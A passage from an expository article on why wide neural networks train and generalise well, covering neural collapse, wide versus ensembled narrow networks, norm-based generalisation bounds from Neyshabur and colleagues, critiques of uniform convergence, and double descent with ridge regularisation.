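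Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) tested this in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* by merging the ten classes of CIFAR-10 in pairs, so that airplanes and dogs shared one label, for example, and birds and horses another. They then trained a ResNet-18 on the five merged labels until it fitted them perfectly. The activations of the last hidden layer collapsed into five groups. Within each group, however, the images still formed two smaller clusters that matched the original classes, even after 1,000 passes through the training data.

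To measure how much of the original labelling could be recovered from the activations, they split each of the five merged classes in two with a standard clustering method that did not use the original labels. They then trained a linear classifier on the frozen activations, using the ten clusters as labels. Its accuracy on the original ten-class test set was above 93%, about the same as for a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels from the start. The procedure did rely on knowing that each merged class had two parts and which cluster corresponded to which original class.

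Birds and horses shared a label, but they have few visual features in common, so the network probably needed separate detectors for each. The clusters for the original classes also appeared early in training, before the five merged groups had fully formed.

Similar subclasses were harder to separate. Yang and colleagues trained a network on the 20 official broad categories of CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, with five related classes in each category. The network separated bicycles and motorcycles from buses, pickup trucks and trains, but mixed the bicycles with the motorcycles. It also mixed crabs with lobsters. As a pair, plain and crossed sevens are arguably closer to bicycles and motorcycles than to birds and horses, so the 93% figure probably overstates how well a network would separate them.

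The experiment shows that some networks keep sub-structure, but it provides little evidence about whether width is the reason. On the photographs, Yang and colleagues varied the learning rate, weight decay and type of network, but did not compare different widths of the same network. DenseNet-121, another image network, also kept the original classes apart, but VGG-18 did not separate them even early in training. Yang and colleagues could not explain why.

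They did vary width in a small synthetic test, in which a network with one hidden layer classified points from eight clusters with merged labels. Wider hidden layers kept the merged clusters further apart, relative to the spread within each cluster. But they also proved, for a similar setting, that a network can keep merged clusters apart with a number of hidden units that grows only as the logarithm of the number of inputs, so great width isn't required, at least when the clusters are well separated.

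### One wide network or many narrow ones

If width helped only by allowing more attempts at finding useful features, a hundred narrow networks with different random starts would explore as much as one wide network with the same total number of units. *How Does Overparameterization Affect Features?* (Duzgun, Jelassi and Li, 2024) makes this comparison with VGG-16 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and with a small transformer on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs.

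The researchers shrank every layer of each network by the same factor and trained many copies of the narrow version from different random starts, using enough copies to match the wide network's number of parameters. They then joined the copies' last hidden layers into one list of features. At one-eighth of the width, a network has roughly 1/64 of the weights, so this takes about 64 copies, and the joint list is about eight times as long as the wide network's own. They trained a linear classifier on each set of features.

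The classifier on the wide network's features had higher test accuracy than those on the narrow networks' features. The gap was small for networks half the original width and grew as the networks got narrower.

Duzgun and colleagues also checked how well a weighted sum of one set of features could reproduce each feature in the other set. Below half the original width, the joint narrow features reproduced the wide network's features less well than a second wide network did. The wide network also failed to capture part of what very narrow networks had learned. Adding what the narrow networks had missed to their features improved the classifier's accuracy, but adding what the wide network had missed to its features did not.

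To explain why narrow networks cannot simply pool their luck, they built an artificial task. Each input contains five signals, s₁ to s₅, each equal to 1 or −1, hidden among noise. The label is the sign of

s₁ + s₂ + s₃·s₄·s₅

A network that detects only s₁ and s₂ gets 75% of the labels right, because s₁ and s₂ agree and determine the label in half the cases, and cancel in the other half, where the network can only guess. Computing the product of the other three signals is a small parity problem, so knowing two of them gives no information about the product.

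The starting weights in this task are such that a random unit rarely responds to any signal. Under weight decay, a unit survives only if the gradient pushes back. A unit that detects s₃ gets no useful push unless other units in the same network detect s₄ and s₅. A narrow network seldom has enough of all three, so the few it starts with fade away. Joining the networks after training is too late to bring them back. The results fit this account:

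| First-layer units per network | Networks joined | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 | 74.1% |
| 250 | 120 | 74.2% |
| 10,000 | 3 | 100% |
| 30,000 | 1 | 100% |

Every row has 30,000 first-layer units in total. The narrow networks all stop near the 75% that s₁ and s₂ can provide. Duzgun and colleagues designed the task to favour width, and they tested the mechanism by experiment but did not prove it. Their work shows how one wide network can beat many narrow ones, but not how often this happens on photographs. It also adds a condition to the idea of a parallel search, that units with complementary roles have to train together.

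Wide networks may also learn things that do not improve accuracy on their original task. When whole hidden layers were visualised, individual units in wide networks did not respond to anything recognisable, but groups of units did. The hidden layers of wide networks also carried more information about the input than those of narrow networks with the same test accuracy. This extra information was useful on a new task. With only the last layer retrained, wider networks did significantly better on the new task, even though width had made no difference to accuracy on the original one.

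### Does the wide layer have to come first?

The XOR and parity networks have only one trained hidden layer, so their wide layer is also their first. Duzgun and colleagues widened every layer of their deep networks together. These results therefore don't show that the first layer matters more than the others.

The first layer should not be too narrow, because later layers cannot recover information it discards. If a fully connected first layer has fewer units than the image has pixels, some changes to the image leave every unit's weighted sum unchanged. Two images that differ only in this way produce the same output in every later layer. MNIST images have 784 pixels, so this applies to any fully connected first layer with fewer than 784 units.

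In practice the loss may be small, because images of digits use only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values. Recanatesi, Advani and colleagues (2019), in *Dimensionality compression and expansion in Deep Neural Networks*, cite an estimate that about 13 numbers are enough to reproduce an MNIST image. A few dozen well-chosen units could therefore keep most of what matters. But training has to find those units from a random start, and the case for a wider layer depends on that search.

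A theorem by Nguyen and Mondelli (2020), in *Global Convergence of Deep Networks with One Wide Layer*, comes closest to a mathematical case for making the first layer the wide one. It applies when the first hidden layer has at least as many units as there are training examples, N. Later layers can be as narrow as desired, as long as none is wider than the one before it. With suitable starting weights, gradient descent then brings the training loss to zero, reducing it by at least a fixed percentage at every step.

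The number N comes from linear algebra. Write the outputs of the first layer as a table with one row for each of the N training examples and one column per unit. With at least N columns, the rows can be linearly independent, meaning that no row is a combination of the others. The next layers can then fit each example's target without changing the outputs for the other examples. As long as the rows stay independent and the later weights are well behaved, the gradient cannot vanish until the training error does, so training cannot stall before then. Most of the proof shows that the weights stay close enough to their starting values for these conditions to hold.

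Nguyen and Mondelli's guarantee that gradient descent will fit all N training examples requires a first layer of N units. For MNIST that is 60,000 units, with 47 million weights in that layer alone. This width applies to specially chosen starting weights. With the common LeCun random initialisation, the required width grows with N², which is 3.6 billion units before counting further factors. Practical networks fit MNIST with a few hundred units. Nguyen and Mondelli also cite a proof that a three-layer network with about √N units per layer, or 245 for MNIST, can memorise any N examples, but that proof shows only that suitable weights exist, not that gradient descent will find them.

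The theorem also doesn't cover test error. It holds for almost any training data and any labels, including random ones, so it applies equally to a network that has found the crossbar and one that has memorised the images. It covers smooth relatives of ReLU and a squared-error loss. It shows that one very wide layer at the front is enough to fit the training data, but not whether the layer has to be that wide or at the front.

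### Where the data spread out

Another approach is to measure how each layer arranges the data. The intrinsic dimension of a set of points is the number of independent directions one can move in within the set. A crumpled sheet of paper sits in three-dimensional space, but a point on it can move in only two directions, so its intrinsic dimension is 2. Images of one class likewise occupy a thin, curved sheet in the space of all pixel values. The sheet's dimension can be estimated from the distances between points, because the number of neighbours within a given distance grows faster with that distance when the dimension is higher.

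Recanatesi and colleagues applied such estimators to every layer of two image networks. The estimated dimension rose through the first layers and fell through the last ones. It was on the order of ten, although the layers had thousands of units. They interpret the rise as the network generating many candidate features, and the fall as the network selecting those that matter for the labels. This would fit a design with wide early layers and narrow later ones.

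The peak usually comes after the first layer, however. Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *Pre-processing and Compression*, measured the same curve for eleven datasets and six networks of the VGG and ResNet types. On average the dimension peaked 57% of the way through the network for everyday images and 35% for medical scans. For MNIST it peaked at about 14, near the middle. The peak was close to the input on only one dataset, of prostate scans. If the spread of the data showed where width is needed, that would usually be in the middle layers.

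The rise in estimated dimension probably does not reflect a rise in the true dimension. A ReLU layer can stretch, fold and flatten a sheet of points, but it cannot turn a two-dimensional sheet into a three-dimensional solid. Without added randomness, the true dimension can therefore only stay the same or fall from one layer to the next. Konz and Mazurowski found that the estimated dimension peaked at roughly double the estimate for the raw images, so either the estimate for the raw images is too low or the one for the hidden layers is too high.

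A likely reason is that estimators work with a limited number of points at a limited distance from each other. A direction in which the pixels vary only slightly hardly affects those distances, so the estimator doesn't count it until a layer amplifies it. The rise would then mean that the early layers amplify faint differences, which helps a classifier but adds no new directions. Recanatesi and colleagues acknowledge that estimation in high-dimensional spaces is a serious challenge, and the two methods they used showed the same trend. But both methods start from distances between a finite sample of points, so they could share the same bias.

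Recanatesi and colleagues found that some of the rise in dimension does not depend on learning, since convolutional layers already increased the local dimension before training. Training added slightly to this increase in the early layers and strongly reduced the dimension in the late ones. When they doubled the number of units in each layer of one network, its accuracy rose by 2.1%, but the dimension of each layer hardly changed. The extra units evidently helped without spreading the data over many more directions, much as the extra units in the XOR problem end up as near-copies of a few useful detectors.

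## What did Neyshabur and colleagues show about width and generalisation in 2018?

The XOR and parity experiments show how a wide network can find patterns that a narrow one misses, but they use small artificial problems. They don't show what happens to test error on ordinary images as units are added. Neyshabur and colleagues measured this, then proved an upper limit on test error that can fall as the hidden layer gets wider, whereas earlier limits of this kind rose with width.

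### Test error after a perfect fit

Neyshabur and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. For each dataset they trained 13 networks, doubling the hidden layer each time from 8 units to 32,768. They used SGD without weight decay, dropout (which switches off random units during training) or batch normalisation (which rescales each unit's values batch by batch). Each run ended when the training loss reached 0.01 or after 1,000 passes through the data. At a loss of 0.01, the network typically gave the right class a probability of about 99%.

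On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, 128 hidden units were enough for zero training error, but test error kept falling as width increased far beyond 128. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so the 128-unit network has about 394,000 weights and the widest has about 101 million, or about 2,000 per training image. Longer training cannot explain the advantage, because the wider networks needed fewer passes through the data to reach the same loss.

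Test error also kept falling with ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 after the network was large enough to fit the training images. The researchers trained 11 versions, multiplying the number of channels in every layer by about 1.4 at each step. They flipped and cropped the images at random, which slightly reduces overfitting on its own, so the networks with one hidden layer, for which they describe no such step, are a cleaner test of the effect of width.

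### Why the existing theory pointed the other way

The widest network has 256 times as many weights as the 128-unit one, so the classical guarantee on its test error, which depends on the number of weights, is much weaker.

By 2018, researchers had already tried basing generalisation bounds on the size of the weights instead of their number. A common measure of size is the Frobenius norm, written ‖U‖ for a table of weights U, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. A bound based on ‖U‖ times ‖V‖ does not depend directly on the number of units, but it still grows with width because each new hidden unit adds random starting weights, which increase ‖U‖ even if training hardly changes them.

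Neyshabur and colleagues measured how far training moves the weights. As they widened the network, the distance ‖U − U⁰‖ between the trained weights U and the starting weights U⁰ fell, while ‖U‖ eventually rose. In small networks, a unit's final weights pointed in a direction almost unrelated to its starting weights, but in large networks the two were nearly aligned.

Neyshabur and colleagues offer an intuition that fits the idea of width as a parallel search. With an unlimited number of random units, the hidden layer would already contain every possible feature, and training would only have to pick the useful ones by adjusting the output weights. A very wide layer comes close to this, so each hidden unit needs little tuning.

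Some earlier bounds measured how far the weights moved from their initial values, but they added up the distances of the individual units. If each of h units moves by β, the Frobenius distance is √h·β, but the sum of the units' distances is h·β, which is √h times as large. That factor was enough to make one leading bound grow with width. When the researchers computed the earlier norm-based bounds on their own trained networks, all of them fell at first and then rose steeply as width increased.

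### Margins and coin flips

The new bound needs two standard tools. One is the margin, the gap between the right class's score and the highest score among the other classes. Doubling all the output weights doubles every score without changing any answer, so a bound based on the size of the weights must measure that size relative to the margins.

The bound therefore replaces the training error with a stricter average. Each training image counts as 0 errors if its margin is above a threshold γ, 1 if its margin is negative, and 1 − margin/γ in between, so a correct classification with a small margin counts as a partial error. (The 2018 paper prints the middle case as margin/γ, which is a mistake because the value has to fall as the margin grows.) In their calculations, the researchers set γ so that 5% of the training images had a smaller margin, which keeps the average at or below 0.05 when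 the network makes no training errors.

The other tool is Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a collection of functions can match random noise. A coin toss assigns each of the N training images a sign, 1 for heads and −1 for tails. For each set of tosses, we find the function in the collection that gives the largest average when its value on each image is multiplied by that image's sign. The Rademacher complexity is the expected value of this largest average over all possible tosses. A single fixed function scores 0, because its agreements and disagreements with the signs cancel on average. A collection whose values can take any pattern of zeros and ones scores ½.

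A standard theorem connects the two. For every function in the collection at once, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training images,

test error ≤ training cost at threshold γ + 2 × complexity + 3√(ln(2/δ) / 2N)

The last term is small, about 0.02 for 50,000 images and δ = 1%. If the complexity is ½, the middle term is 1, and the inequality is useless because an error rate can't exceed 100%. A useful bound therefore requires a collection of networks large enough to contain the trained network but small enough to have low complexity.

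### Unit capacity and unit impact

Neyshabur and colleagues define the collection as all networks whose hidden units stay within given limits on two quantities, capacity and impact. The capacity of hidden unit i, written βᵢ, is the distance between its incoming weights before and after training. Its impact, αᵢ, is the length of the vector of its outgoing weights, which determines how strongly the unit can affect the class scores.

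Their Theorem 1 bounds the complexity of this collection, after applying the margin-based cost:

complexity ≤ (2√(2K) + 2) / (γN) × Σ αᵢ (βᵢ‖X‖ + ‖uᵢ⁰X‖)

The sum runs over the h hidden units. ‖X‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of all the pixel values in the training set. If the images have similar brightness, ‖X‖ grows as √N, so dividing by N leaves a factor of 1/√N, which means more data tightens the bound. ‖uᵢ⁰X‖ is the overall size of unit i's weighted sums on the training images before training. The number of classes K appears only in the factor in front, which is about 11 for ten classes and 30 for a hundred.

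Older proofs used only the maximum factor by which a whole layer could stretch the difference between two inputs. This proof splits the complexity into one contribution per hidden unit, so the bound contains the product of each unit's capacity and impact.

Adding units adds terms to the sum, but the sum can still shrink. Suppose all units are alike, and each unit's capacity and impact shrink as 1/√h. Each product αᵢβᵢ is then proportional to 1/h, and the h products add up to a constant. If capacity and impact both shrink faster, the sum falls as h grows. The table shows the sum relative to its value at 128 units, for three made-up rates of shrinkage.

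| Capacity and impact each shrink as | 128 units | 2,048 units | 32,768 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| h^(−0.4) | 1 | 1.74 | 3.03 |
| h^(−0.5) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| h^(−0.6) | 1 | 0.57 | 0.33 |

On the trained networks, both quantities shrank faster than 1/√h. This measurement makes Theorem 1 a possible explanation, because the theorem alone allows the bound to rise or fall as the network widens.

The part of the sum with the initial weights does not include βᵢ, so only the shrinking impact reduces it. How it behaves depends on the scale of those random initial weights.

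### The price of not knowing the limits in advance

Theorem 1 has a catch. It applies to limits αᵢ and βᵢ that someone fixes before training, whereas the values of interest are the ones measured afterwards. Theorem 2 removes the catch by covering all the possible limits with a finite grid, applying Theorem 1 at every grid point and paying for the number of points. Up to constants and logarithms, it states that

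test error ≤ training cost at threshold γ + √K‖V‖(‖U − U⁰‖‖X‖ + ‖U⁰X‖) / (γN) + √(h/N)

The product of the norms ‖V‖ and ‖U − U⁰‖ replaces the sum of the αᵢβᵢ over units. ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of the αᵢ², and ‖U − U⁰‖ is the square root of the sum of the βᵢ². The product is never smaller than the sum it replaces, and the two are equal when all the units are alike.

The last term comes from the grid. A grid over h separate limits has a number of points that grows exponentially with h, and the term depends on the logarithm of that number, which grows in proportion to h. In the paper, the term is about 3√(5h/N). For CIFAR-10, with N = 50,000, this is 0.34 at 128 units, passes 1 at about 1,100 units and reaches 5.4 at 32,768. Neyshabur and colleagues call the term small in the range they studied, but it is small only relative to the main term, which is large.

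They suspected that the extra term might be an artifact of their proof. A further theorem nearly removes it by replacing the usual norm with one that gives more weight to the largest units. The main term then stays about the same size if all units have similar capacities and impacts, but grows if a few units dominate.

The main term is harder to improve. In the case of one output and starting weights of zero, Theorem 3 gives a set of training inputs for which the complexity is at least a constant times

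Σ αᵢβᵢ ‖X‖ / N

This matches the upper bound apart from the constant and the margin. So no proof that uses only the capacities, the impacts and the size of the inputs can do much better, even if it also limits how far the change in the hidden layer can stretch an input. The inputs in the proof are very artificial, as each has a single nonzero entry. The theorem does not rule out tighter bounds that use some property of real images, or of the particular weights that SGD finds.

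### How much of the effect the bound explains

The researchers calculated their bound and earlier bounds for the same trained networks, including all the constants. Theirs was the only one that kept falling as width increased, even in networks with about 100 million weights, and above 1,024 units it was lower than the bound based on counting weights. They also trained a network on random labels. When they divided each image's margin by their complexity measure, the distributions for true and random labels differed as expected from how well the networks generalised.

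The bound does not guarantee anything about test error. Bounds of this kind are roughly √(C/N), where C is the effective capacity and N is the number of training images. C was far larger than N, so the limit on test error was well above 1, the highest value test error can take. Neyshabur and colleagues present the bound as a tool for comparing networks of different sizes, but such comparisons are weak evidence because test error fell with width, and any quantity that also falls with width will appear to track it. The random-label check helps because it compares networks that differ in something other than size.

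They also note that the theorems cover only networks with one hidden layer and don't explain why SGD finds weights with low capacity and impact. The 2019 ICLR version of the paper, *The role of over-parametrization in generalization of neural networks*, is more cautious. Its abstract limits the match with test error to the range of sizes in the experiments, and says the bound "could partly explain" the benefit of width, where the 2018 abstract said "could potentially explain". Double descent also shows that test error does not always fall as width increases.

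Allen-Zhu, Li and Liang (2018), in *Learning and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks, Going Beyond Two Layers*, argued that a bound on networks with small weights is of little use without a proof that training reaches a network with both small weights and a small training loss. They proved this for cases where some small network with smooth units predicts the labels well. In those cases, a much wider ReLU network with one or two hidden layers, trained by SGD or a variant of it, will do nearly as well on new data. The number of examples needed grows only with powers of the logarithm of the wide network's size. They reasoned that a wide enough network has a good solution close to every point that training passes through. But the result requires the labels to follow a fairly simple rule, and it holds only for a carefully scaled training procedure.

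### A bound that barely improves with more data

A good explanation of generalisation should also account for the effect of more training data. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) applied this test in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*. Uniform convergence is the classical approach of covering a whole collection of functions at once, which the bounds above also use.

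They trained networks of depth 5 with 1,024 units per layer on N images from MNIST, varying N. To keep the comparison fair, they stopped each run when 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10. Test error fell as N^(−0.43), so doubling the data cut it by about a quarter. Two well-known bounds for deep networks grew as N^0.68, so doubling the data made them about 60% larger. The bounds grew because the distance from the starting weights and another measure of weight size both increased with N. These runs used one image per step, and the bounds behaved better with larger batches.

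The 2018 bound for one hidden layer was only slightly better. With 50,000 hidden units, its main term fell as N^(−0.066), where N is the number of training examples, while test error fell as N^(−0.35). Sixteen times as much data would cut the main term by 17% and the test error by 62%. The distance of the weights from their starting values therefore explains the effect of width better than the effect of data, which is a reason to doubt that it is the whole explanation. The guarantee proved by Allen-Zhu and colleagues has a similar weakness, as Nagarajan and Kolter put its rate at no better than N^(−0.16).

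They then argued that the problem is uniform convergence itself. Their simplest example is a linear classifier with two classes, labelled 1 and −1. Each input has a short part that depends on the class and a long part that is random noise, with far more noise values than there are training examples. Training is a single step from zero weights that adds up the training inputs, each multiplied by its label.

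On a new input of class 1, the short part contributes 4 to the score. The noise contributes almost nothing, because it is unrelated to the noise in the weights, so the classifier has a very low test error. On a training input, the noise adds about 32, because the weights contain a copy of that noise. Reversing the sign of the noise in every training input, without changing the labels, makes its contribution about −32. The score becomes about −28, and the classifier gets all of these inputs wrong.

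The reversed dataset is just as likely to occur as the original, since the noise is symmetrical. A uniform convergence bound has to hold for nearly all datasets and for every classifier that training might produce from them. It must therefore cover a classifier with almost no test error paired with a dataset on which it is always wrong, so the bound is close to 1. Restricting the collection to classifiers that training produces, all with low test error, doesn't help, because these are the classifiers that make the bound so large.

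They found the same effect in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units, trained normally to distinguish points on two spheres, one slightly larger than the other. Test error fell steadily with more data. But when they moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified every moved point. They conjecture that SGD finds a boundary that is simple overall but has many tiny distortions around the training points, which weaken the bound but hardly affect accuracy on new data.

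Nagarajan and Kolter prove their objection in the linear case only for a constructed problem, and for networks they rely on an experiment. Their argument applies only to two-sided bounds, which limit the gap between training and test error in both directions, although they note that existing methods give bounds of this kind or reduce to them. They also say that uniform convergence may still work for networks trained with explicit regularisation such as weight decay.

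### What later bounds achieve

In 2019, most generalisation bounds that gave informative numbers for realistic networks applied to an altered version of the trained network. Nagarajan and Kolter list one for MNIST that holds after adding tuned random noise to the weights, and one for ImageNet that holds for a compressed network with noise. Newer work has partly removed the need for these alterations.

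*Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks* (Lei and Xie, 2026) builds directly on the 2018 work. It bounds the gap between training and test loss using the path-norm of the distance from initialisation. For a network with one output, this is Σ αᵢβᵢ, the sum of each unit's capacity times its impact. In the proof, allowing for limits not known in advance loosens the bound only logarithmically in the width, so the √(h/N) term disappears. The bound also covers many kinds of unit besides ReLU, and a lower bound matches it up to a logarithmic factor.

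They tested the bound on two tasks with two classes each, distinguishing ones from sevens in MNIST and airplanes from cars in CIFAR-10. The networks had from 64 up to 262,144 hidden units on MNIST and up to 131,072 on CIFAR-10. Theirs was the only bound that stayed below 1 throughout, including for a network with over 200 million weights and only 13,007 training images. This is progress on the original problem, since the bound now rules out some error rates without any change to the network. A bound just below 1 is still weak, because guessing between two classes is wrong only half the time. The path-norm stayed roughly level as the networks widened, so the bound shows that extra width need not hurt, but it gives little reason to expect width to help.

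Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, deal with deep networks. They give each trained network its own complexity, which they call its Riemannian Dimension. In simplified form, their bound on the gap between test and training loss is

√( (1/N) × Σ (width of layer + width of previous layer) × effective rank )

The sum runs over the layers. The effective rank is the number of directions in which the previous layer's activations vary noticeably across the training images. A very wide layer adds little to the sum if its activations vary in only a few directions, as with the near-copies in the XOR network.

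Their main test of width uses networks with nine hidden layers on MNIST. The first two hidden layers always have 2,048 units, and the other seven all have the same width, which varies from 64 to 4,096 units across networks. The gap in the table is test error minus training error, in percentage points.

| Width of the last seven layers | Weights (millions) | Measured gap | Riemannian Dimension (millions) |
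|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 6.0 | 2.05 | 64.3 |
| 128 | 6.2 | 1.87 | 61.0 |
| 256 | 6.7 | 1.91 | 55.9 |
| 512 | 8.4 | 1.86 | 53.2 |
| 1,024 | 14.2 | 2.15 | 52.7 |
| 2,048 | 35.2 | 1.60 | 49.7 |
| 4,096 | 114.9 | 2.10 | 48.0 |

The complexity fell with each increase in width, by a quarter in all, while the number of weights grew 19-fold. In the widest network, the last hidden layer had 4,096 units but an effective rank of 14, not far above the nine directions that full neural collapse would leave for ten classes. Most of the fall in total rank came from the second of the two fixed layers, whose rank dropped from 2,048 to 1,009 as the later layers widened.

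The measured gap, however, shows no clear trend. With 10,000 test images, chance alone shifts an error rate of 2% by about 0.14 points, so most of the differences in the gap may be noise. The table shows that complexity falls with width, but it cannot show that lower complexity predicts better generalisation, because generalisation hardly changed. Li and Xu found a closer match between complexity and the gap when depth varied. From a 20-layer to a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, the gap fell from 7.5 to 5.8 points and the complexity fell from 8.8 million to 2.6 million, though it rose between the first two sizes.

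The numbers are also still too large to guarantee anything. With 60,000 training images and a dimension of 48 million, the simplified formula gives about 28, but the gap can be at most 1. The calculation also uses a product of layer norms in place of a measure of how strongly later layers amplify a change, which gives a valid limit only under conditions that Li and Xu did not establish for these networks. The version of their theorem that needs only the training data relies on a condition about the learned features that they leave as an open problem.

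Li and Xu present their method as a move beyond uniform convergence. Nagarajan and Kolter had argued in 2019 that giving each trained network its own value does not by itself escape their objection to uniform convergence. Li and Xu trained with weight decay, a case that argument left open, so their experiments do not settle the disagreement.

*Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) reports much smaller upper bounds on test error. PAC-Bayes bounds start from a probability distribution over possible networks, chosen before seeing the data, and grow as the result of training departs further from it. On a ten-class image task, the paper reports bounds of 8.8% to 10.3% for six networks, from a linear classifier with 7,850 parameters to a convolutional network with 4.2 million. The largest network had a test error of 0.82% and a bound of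 8.78%, while an older type of bound gave 947%. The 8.78% bound is about ten times the test error but is still a real guarantee, and the bound did not get worse in the largest network. However, the six networks differ in type as well as size, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of width.

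## When does adding width raise the test error?

Extra width helped in the experiments of Neyshabur and colleagues, but other researchers have found a range of widths in which adding units raises the test error. This range usually lies around the interpolation threshold, the size at which training error first reaches zero.

### A curve that falls twice

As a model grows, its test error first falls and then rises, as in the classical U-shaped curve, and peaks near the interpolation threshold. Past the threshold it falls again, often below the bottom of the U. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) named this pattern double descent in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*.

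In one experiment, researchers kept a network's hidden weights at their random starting values and trained only the output weights. They fitted it to 10,000 MNIST images with a squared-error loss. When many sets of output weights fitted the images perfectly, they chose the set with the smallest sum of squares. Test error peaked at 10,000 hidden units, one per image, where the network was useless for classifying new digits. Adding more units reduced the error sharply, and it eventually fell below that of the best small network.

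They found a similar curve when they trained all the weights of a network with one hidden layer on 4,000 MNIST images. Test error peaked where the number of parameters equalled the number of images times the number of classes, which is 40,000 parameters, or about 50 hidden units. Below that size, they started each network from the trained weights of a smaller one, because SGD on small networks depends heavily on the starting weights. With fresh random weights, the peak was noisier but still visible.

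The peak is narrow, so a sweep that doubles the width at every step, as Neyshabur's did, could miss it.

### Wrong labels turn a plateau into a peak

In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) looked for the pattern in larger networks. They used ResNet18s whose four groups of layers have k, 2k, 4k and 8k channels, and varied k up to its standard value of 64. They trained each network for 4,000 passes through CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, without weight decay or dropout, using Adam, a variant of SGD that sets the step size separately for each weight. Before training, they replaced between 0 and 20% of the labels with random wrong ones.

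On CIFAR-10 with correct labels, test error levelled off near the threshold and then went on falling. With some labels wrong, it peaked there instead. Raising the share of wrong labels made the peak more prominent and moved it towards wider networks, because a network needs more capacity to memorise labels that follow no pattern. On CIFAR-100, and in small transformers for translation, a peak appeared even when no wrong labels were added. Nakkiran and colleagues regard wrong labels as a stand-in for anything that makes a task hard for a given kind of network, which would explain these peaks.

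More training data also moves the peak towards larger models, so extra data can raise the test error. At some sizes, a translation model did worse with 18,000 training sentences than with 4,000, because the larger set brought the model close to the threshold.

To cover all these cases, Nakkiran and colleagues defined the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples on which it reaches roughly zero training error. They expect that increasing this complexity can raise the test error when it is close to the number of training examples. Extra width and longer training both increase it. Consistent with this, the test error of large networks trained on partly wrong labels fell, rose and fell again during a single run. The hypothesis is still informal because it does not specify how close the two numbers must be for the test error to rise.

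### A case that algebra can solve

In *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) derived the whole test-error curve for linear regression. Each training example has p input numbers, which are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and a target equal to a weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise. The learner estimates the p weights from n examples.

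Let g = p/n be the number of weights per example. Suppose the squares of the true weights add up to 1 and the noise has variance 0.25. The risk is the average squared difference between the prediction for a new input and its noise-free target, so a learner that always predicts zero has a risk of 1.

Below g = 1, there is one best fit. Above it, infinitely many lists of weights fit the examples exactly, and the learner takes the shortest one. Gradient descent finds the same list if it starts from zero, without any explicit penalty on large weights. For large n and p, the risk is

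0.25g / (1 − g) when g is below 1

(1 − 1/g) + 0.25/(g − 1) when g is above 1

| Weights per example (g) | Risk from missed signal | Risk from noise | Total risk | Squared length of fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 3.25 |
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 2.50 | 2.59 | 3.41 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.93 | 0.13 |

The risk grows without limit as g approaches 1 from either side. Above g = 1, it falls to a minimum of 0.75 at g = 2, then rises towards 1. The second descent does not reach as low a risk as the first in this case, since every model with g below 0.75 has a risk lower than 0.75.

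Noise in the targets causes the peak. When there are nearly as many weights as examples, some combination of the inputs hardly varies across the training set, so the data barely constrain the weight on that combination. Suppose the combination equals 0.01 in a training example, and noise has shifted the target by 0.5. To fit the example exactly, the learner has to change the weight on the combination by 50. In a new input the combination is typically around 1, so the prediction is wrong by about 50.

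With many more weights than examples, the learner can fit the same noise by slightly changing many weights. The fitted weight vector gets shorter (last column), and the noise distorts new predictions less. The distortion is no greater at g = 2 than at g = 0.5.

The shortest list misses more of the true signal as g grows. It is a combination of the n training inputs, so it is confined to n of the p dimensions. On average it captures n/p, or 1/g, of the true signal and misses the remaining 1 − 1/g.

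An experiment by Nakkiran and colleagues suggests that noise plays a similar part in real networks. They trained five ResNet18s of the same size, each with its own random set of wrong labels, and combined their predictions by voting. Voting cancels errors that differ from one network to the next, and it helped most near the threshold.

### When the larger model wins

The regression example favours small models because the total signal is 1 however many inputs there are, so even the smallest model's inputs carry all of it. Hastie and colleagues also studied two versions that favour small models less.

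In one case, the target depends partly on inputs that the model does not receive. Each added input reduces the missing part. If the missing part is large enough, the lowest risk lies past the threshold, although adding more inputs eventually raises the risk.

In the other model, every input is a noisy reading of a few hidden variables. Extra inputs work like extra thermometers in one room, because their errors average out. For natural settings of this model, the risk keeps falling past the threshold and is lowest in the limit of infinitely many inputs per example. Images may resemble this model, since neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information.

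All these models have fixed inputs, whereas a neural network learns its own features. Hastie and colleagues connect their results to networks only in the regime where training hardly moves the weights. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, cautions that a theorem for this regime may explain why very wide networks train successfully but not how they learn features.

### Regularisation can remove the peak

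If the peak comes from extreme weights that fit noise, penalizing large weights should lower it. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* using ridge regression, the linear counterpart of weight decay, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

For inputs like those in the example, with a normal distribution, the best λ is p times the noise variance divided by the signal, here 0.25p. They proved that with this λ, more data never raises the expected error. Applied to the example, their formula gives these risks:

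| Weights per example (g) | No penalty | Best penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 2.25 | 0.35 |
| 1.1 | 2.59 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.64 |

Without a penalty, nearly doubling the data, which moves g from 2 to 1.1, raises the risk from 0.75 to 2.59. With the best penalty, the same change lowers the risk from 0.64 to 0.43.

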